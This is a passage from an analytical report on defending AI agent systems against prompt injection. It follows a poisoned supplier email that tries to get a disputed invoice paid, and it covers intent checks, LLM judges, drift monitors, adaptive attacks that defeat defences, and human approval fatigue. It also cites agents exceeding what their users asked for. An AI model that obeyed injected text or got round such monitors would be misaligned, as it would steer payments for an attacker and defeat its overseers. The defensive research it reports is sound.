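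He proposes treating the model as a confused deputy instead, like Hardy's compiler. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by having it use the requester's rights, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" because he thinks no such repair will remove the risk completely. He sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix of the kind SQL injection has. He advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says that if they can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may be unsuitable for a language model.

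Most of the advice that follows from this is compatible with zero trust. Designers should assume that an attacker who injects text can do anything the model's tools allow, and constrain those tools with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. Companies should also log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures can serve as a warning. David C distrusts products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also distrusts filters for known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack.

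He also passes on a rule from a social media discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the case of the October invoices, once the orchestrator had opened a supplier's email, it would have only that supplier's privileges. It could no longer ask the payments subagent to pay anyone, so both instructions would fail, along with every legitimate payment that depended on reading the mail. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

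Many specialists share the Centre's pessimism. *SoK (2026)*, a survey of injection attacks, reports broad agreement that the problem is, in practice, "not solvable, only containable". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of OWASP calling it an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June.

The best evidence on the other side is the progress in training. The strongest adaptive attacks broke Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time, and SecPO now holds one such attack to an 8.8% success rate even after 800 attempts. Companies accept imperfect spam filters and locks, so an optimist could argue that defenses against injection don't have to be perfect either. The survey also includes a conjecture that successful injections follow a limited number of patterns, despite their endless wordings. If it is correct, defenders could train against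 those patterns, and failure rates might fall much further.

The optimist's argument holds for Instruction A, which asks for something the manager never mentioned. If the company receives 200 poisoned emails a year and each has a 1% chance of hijacking the orchestrator, it should expect about two hijackings a year, and rules in the payments software can keep both from changing a bank account. David C could accept this, since he denies only that the risk will disappear.

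Lower injection rates help much less with Instruction B. Even an orchestrator that never followed instructions in its mail would have to decide whether a colleague's complaint about invoice 1187 still applies, and whether the later message saying it has been settled is true.

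## Checking instructions against the user's original request

Instruction B passes every credential check because none of them compares it with what the finance manager asked for. The main proposed fix is to add an intent check, which usually uses a language model to judge whether an instruction serves the user's original request. A policy decision point can then grant access only if the instruction passes this check as well as the others.

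### How an intent check works

For the October invoices, the procedure would run like this:

1. Before the orchestrator starts, ordinary software saves the manager's request where no agent can change it, and gives the job a number.
2. The orchestrator sends an instruction with that number, and a gateway holds it.
3. The decision point fetches the saved request itself. It doesn't accept a copy from the orchestrator.
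4. It compares the instruction with the request.
5. It allows the instruction, blocks it and returns a reason, or asks the manager.
6. It repeats the comparison when the subagent calls the payments software, because the call may differ from the instruction.

Fetching the original request is particularly important when one agent instructs another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks fully authorized. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore runs a check that can refuse the task when an orchestrator delegates it. It runs another check when the results come back, but this one only adds a warning.

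A program can still drop part of a saved request when interpreting it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) separates expressed intent (what the user wrote), inferred intent (a program's interpretation of it) and authorized intent (the part of that interpretation that policy permits). Enforcement relies on a server-side record of what the user's request permits. If the program shortens the manager's request to "pay the October invoices that match a purchase order", the system will enforce that version and ignore disputes.

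### A language model as judge

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early intent check. A language model extracts the instructions from each message, including any in tool results, and scores each instruction from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each of the user's goals. Task Shield intervenes when an instruction scores zero for every goal. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 73.20% of its tasks with the check and 69.07% without it.

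A threshold of zero is suited to attacks unrelated to the user's task. The demand for a new bank account in Instruction A might well score zero. Instruction B is to pay an October invoice, which contributes to paying the October invoices, so it passes. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of attack, where the harmful outcome is close to what the user wanted. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt to their check.

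Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default on several plans in August 2026, is a more cautious design. Its judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, which might argue for a bad action, and the tool results, where hostile text usually enters. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about only those:

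| Stages used | Honest actions blocked | Real excesses missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The columns come from 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. The finance manager's request to pay the October invoices could easily look like consent to pay invoice 1187.

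Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the judge with attacks designed to expose its failures. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Without the extra safeguards, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all the resistance. The effect of an automatic reviewer is clearer with GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer.

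An outside test produced much worse figures. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios about jobs such as cleaning up code branches, and varied how precisely the request identified its target. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81.0%) and flagged 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). Some of the 115 may have bypassed the intent check, because auto mode permits edits inside a project without sending them to the judge. Even so, the result suggests an intent check performs far worse when the request is ambiguous.

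Developers publish little about how much delay these checks add. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible small effect on cost and the time each tool call takes.

### A structured statement of intent

The company could leave less to interpretation by having the manager state her purpose in a fixed form. In *Bounded Agents*, whoever starts a session declares its objective, the permitted resources and actions, and anything prohibited. The declaration follows the attenuation rule, and software can either block a violation or allow and log it. A company can start with logging to count the false alarms on its own work before it blocks anything.

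Like Google's Agent Payments Protocol, *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) has the user sign mandates for particular transactions. Because users may not want to sign every intention in advance, the proposal also offers a standing policy for flexible tasks such as the October job.

A signature can't show that a person intended the specific action that followed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this problem the "intent gap".

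*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) carries the text of the user's intent in signed delegation tokens to try to narrow the gap. When an agent delegates a task, a service searches it for suspicious words and uses a small text-comparison model to check whether it contradicts the user's request. Other layers compare the agent's calls and outputs with lists of permitted ones. Together, the layers caught all 150 attacks in Patil's own benchmark of 516 scenarios, with no false alarms.

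Most of the success seems to come from the lists. The comparison model detected 1.7% of malicious tasks before Patil trained it on government examples and 88.3% afterwards. When Patil reworded the tasks more carefully, the intent check caught only 3 of 23. The service also overrides the model when it finds a contradiction if the task contains ordinary workflow language and no suspicious words. For example, "Pay invoice 1187" would probably pass even if the model found a contradiction.

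### Monitoring a whole session for drift

A series of actions can depart from the user's purpose even when each action looks reasonable. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa et al., 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that compares an agent's whole sequence of actions with the user's objective during a run. In Meta's own test, it detected over 80% of hijackings and raised false alarms on fewer than 4% of runs without a hijacking.

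On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck reduced successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9% and completed tasks from 47.7% to 43.1%, so it interrupted about one in ten runs that would have succeeded. Chennabasappa and colleagues report "significantly higher latency" but don't give a figure in seconds in their main results. Their small text filter classifies a passage in 92 milliseconds or less. AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic removes, so it has more evidence but also more text that an attacker may have influenced.

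*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's behaviour with the purpose for which a company deployed it instead of with the user's latest request. On 10,536 recorded AgentDojo runs, the paper's monitor was better than AlignmentCheck at ranking successful attacks above other runs. The monitor would be little help with Instruction B, because paying October's invoices is what the payments subagent is for. It also evaluates a run after the run has finished, so the payments software would have to hold every payment until the evaluation was complete.

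*DriftNet* (2026) uses a model trained to find where in a run an agent turned towards the attacker's goal. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.983 out of 1. It flagged none of 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an attack, and 2.9% of honest runs that resembled attacks. *AgentDrift* (2026) provides 12,536 labelled runs for testing such detectors, including both of these difficult kinds. But Instruction B involves hardly any drift, because the agents pay invoice 1187 the same way as the invoices before and after it.

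### Attackers who adapt to the check

Nearly all of these detection rates come from tests using attacks that were not tailored to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% for most of them. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero.

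He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller but still large effect in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. On one small model, the highest attack success rate for each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. They attribute this partly to defences that check whether retrieved text looks like an injection, since an attacker can keep rewording it. This is a good argument for comparing actions with the user's task, which stays the same however the injection is worded. They trained models to make that comparison, and no adaptive attack against these models succeeded more than 10% of the time. The work comes from the same three universities as PIPETTE and reports similar figures, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

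### Why most alarms would be false

Even a check that performs well in tests can produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. As an illustration, suppose a company's agents send 10,000 instructions a day and an attacker has influenced one. A check detects 95% of hijacked instructions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On an average day it produces

9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct ones

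Only about 0.94% of alarms are correct (0.95 ÷ 100.94). For half of them to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about one legitimate instruction in 10,500.

Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. In the test by Copty and colleagues, 23.5% of runs were successful attacks. Their published figures imply the false-alarm rates below, and the last column applies those rates to the company's one hijacked instruction in 10,000:

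| Monitor | Attacks detected | Correct alarms in the test | Implied false-alarm rate | Correct alarms at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | 91.2% | 95.9% | 1.2% | 0.75% |
| Purpose-based monitor | 93.3% | 75.9% | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| Monitor with no information about the agent's purpose | 70.1% | 65.3% | 11.5% | 0.06% |

The implied rates are only a rough guide to ordinary work, because all but 97 of the runs without a successful attack included a failed attack. The balance between missed attacks and false alarms also depends on the threshold.

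False alarms also accumulate within a task. If five independent checks each flag 1% of honest work, the share of honest tasks that at least one of them interrupts is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If the checks always make the same mistakes, they interrupt only 1%, but repeating them catches no more attacks. Five independent checks that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss about three attacks in ten million, while five identical checks would still miss 5%.

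The errors of real checks partly overlap. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time with Meta's text filter alone and 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone. If the two made independent errors, about 1.2% of attacks would succeed against both, but Chennabasappa and colleagues measured 1.75%. A company that repeats a check should therefore use different models and give them different evidence, and it shouldn't estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the individual ones.

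It can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer instructions. If ordinary rules narrow the 10,000 to 200 payments without excluding the hijacked one, the same check produces about two false alarms a day, and 32% of its alarms are correct.

### What the judge must read to stop Instruction B

If the company copies Claude Code's approach and gives the judge only the manager's request and Instruction B, the judge won't see the poisoned email, but it also won't see the dispute over invoice 1187. It would have no basis for singling out 1187, so it could only let all the October payments through or refer all of them to the manager.

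The judge needs the email thread to do better. If the orchestrator chooses which messages to pass on, a hijacked orchestrator can leave the thread out. If the judge searches the mailbox for "1187" itself, it finds both the thread and the poisoned email. It then has to weigh a colleague's complaint against the poisoned email's claim that the invoice is ready to pay, which is the same problem the orchestrator had. The attacker can also include text addressed to the judge in that email.

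*Agent-Sentry* (2026) deals with a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill and the agent takes the account number from a file. The judge receives short excerpts from the file, marked as data. It allows a value that comes from ordinary descriptive text and blocks one that comes from a passage that contains orders or claims of authority. This could catch a crude version of the poisoned email, but it could miss a false statement such as "invoice 1187 is ready to pay", which reads as ordinary description.

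The company might do better to ask a narrower question and keep the messages apart. A model with no tools could read one email at a time and fill in a form with the invoice number and whether the email disputes it. Ordinary code would then hold any invoice with a reported dispute until a person released it. This would be the register of disputes suggested earlier, with a model entering the data. The model never reads the poisoned email together with the colleague's complaint, so the email can't change how the model interprets the complaint. At worst, the email adds a false dispute and delays a payment.

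This arrangement would probably stop Instruction B, but it has weaknesses. The model could misread a complaint that makes sense only alongside earlier messages, and an attacker who can reply in the thread could add text to the complaint. Every dispute the company had already settled would also stay on hold until someone cleared it.

### Asking the user

The company could have the manager approve each payment instead of the judge, but people are less reliable at this than they might seem. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe actions, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, but an experiment found that many people did not review carefully.

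Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had approved 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

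Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the alternative. The testers also weren't protecting their own systems, so they were probably less careful than a finance manager would be with her company's money. The overlap between the errors is harder to dismiss. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Adding a tired reviewer after an automatic check may therefore help less than the reviewer's average performance suggests.

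Other research also finds that approval is weak protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the excessive actions shown in prompts, depending on which of three permission systems they were given. In an initial sample of 94 participants, rules that people wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than human approval did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, so a company shouldn't treat them as evidence of what a user wants.

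The content of the prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. A prompt that asks the manager to approve "$18,400 to a listed supplier" also gives too little information, because it doesn't mention the dispute, which is in a colleague's email that she may never have seen.

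Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests asking the manager once about the whole October batch, using a list that links each invoice to every message that mentions it. The payments software should ask her directly, because a hijacked orchestrator could write a misleading question. An agent can also become more vulnerable to injected instructions when it stops to seek clarification, according to *ASPI* (2026).

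### When an imperfect check is worth having

An intent check can be worthwhile even if 99% of its alarms are false. Let *L* be the average loss that a correct alarm prevents and *c* the cost of dealing with a false one. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, the illustrative check of 10,000 instructions pays for itself if

0.95*L* > 100*c*

If a false alarm costs $5 of someone's time, *L* has to exceed about $526. If an attacker adapts to the check and cuts detection to 13%, as in Patil's rewording test, *L* has to exceed about $3,850.

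Stopping Instruction A would easily justify that cost, but a fixed rule in the payments software already blocks it. The check's benefit in cases like Instruction B therefore has to justify the cost. In those cases, the loss may be well below the $18,400 paid, because the money goes to a real supplier and the company may recover some of it.

The check also needs to be backed by firm limits, such as task-specific permissions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated a combination of safeguards that included these permissions. Adding model-based guardrails reduced the success of single injection attempts from 4% to 0.3%, but also prevented 4.5% of honest task completions. When the attacker controlled the model completely, attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time with or without the added guardrails. Guardrails without the permissions failed against every attacker who could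 make up to 25 attempts, though the simulation assumed that guardrails weaken as attempts continue.

To limit repeated attempts, Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. After a single refusal, the agent can look for a safer approach, so most false alarms lead to a retry rather than ending the whole job. For the October invoices, a false alarm would only delay a payment, so the company could set the check to flag more payments than it would tolerate in a system that had to respond within seconds.
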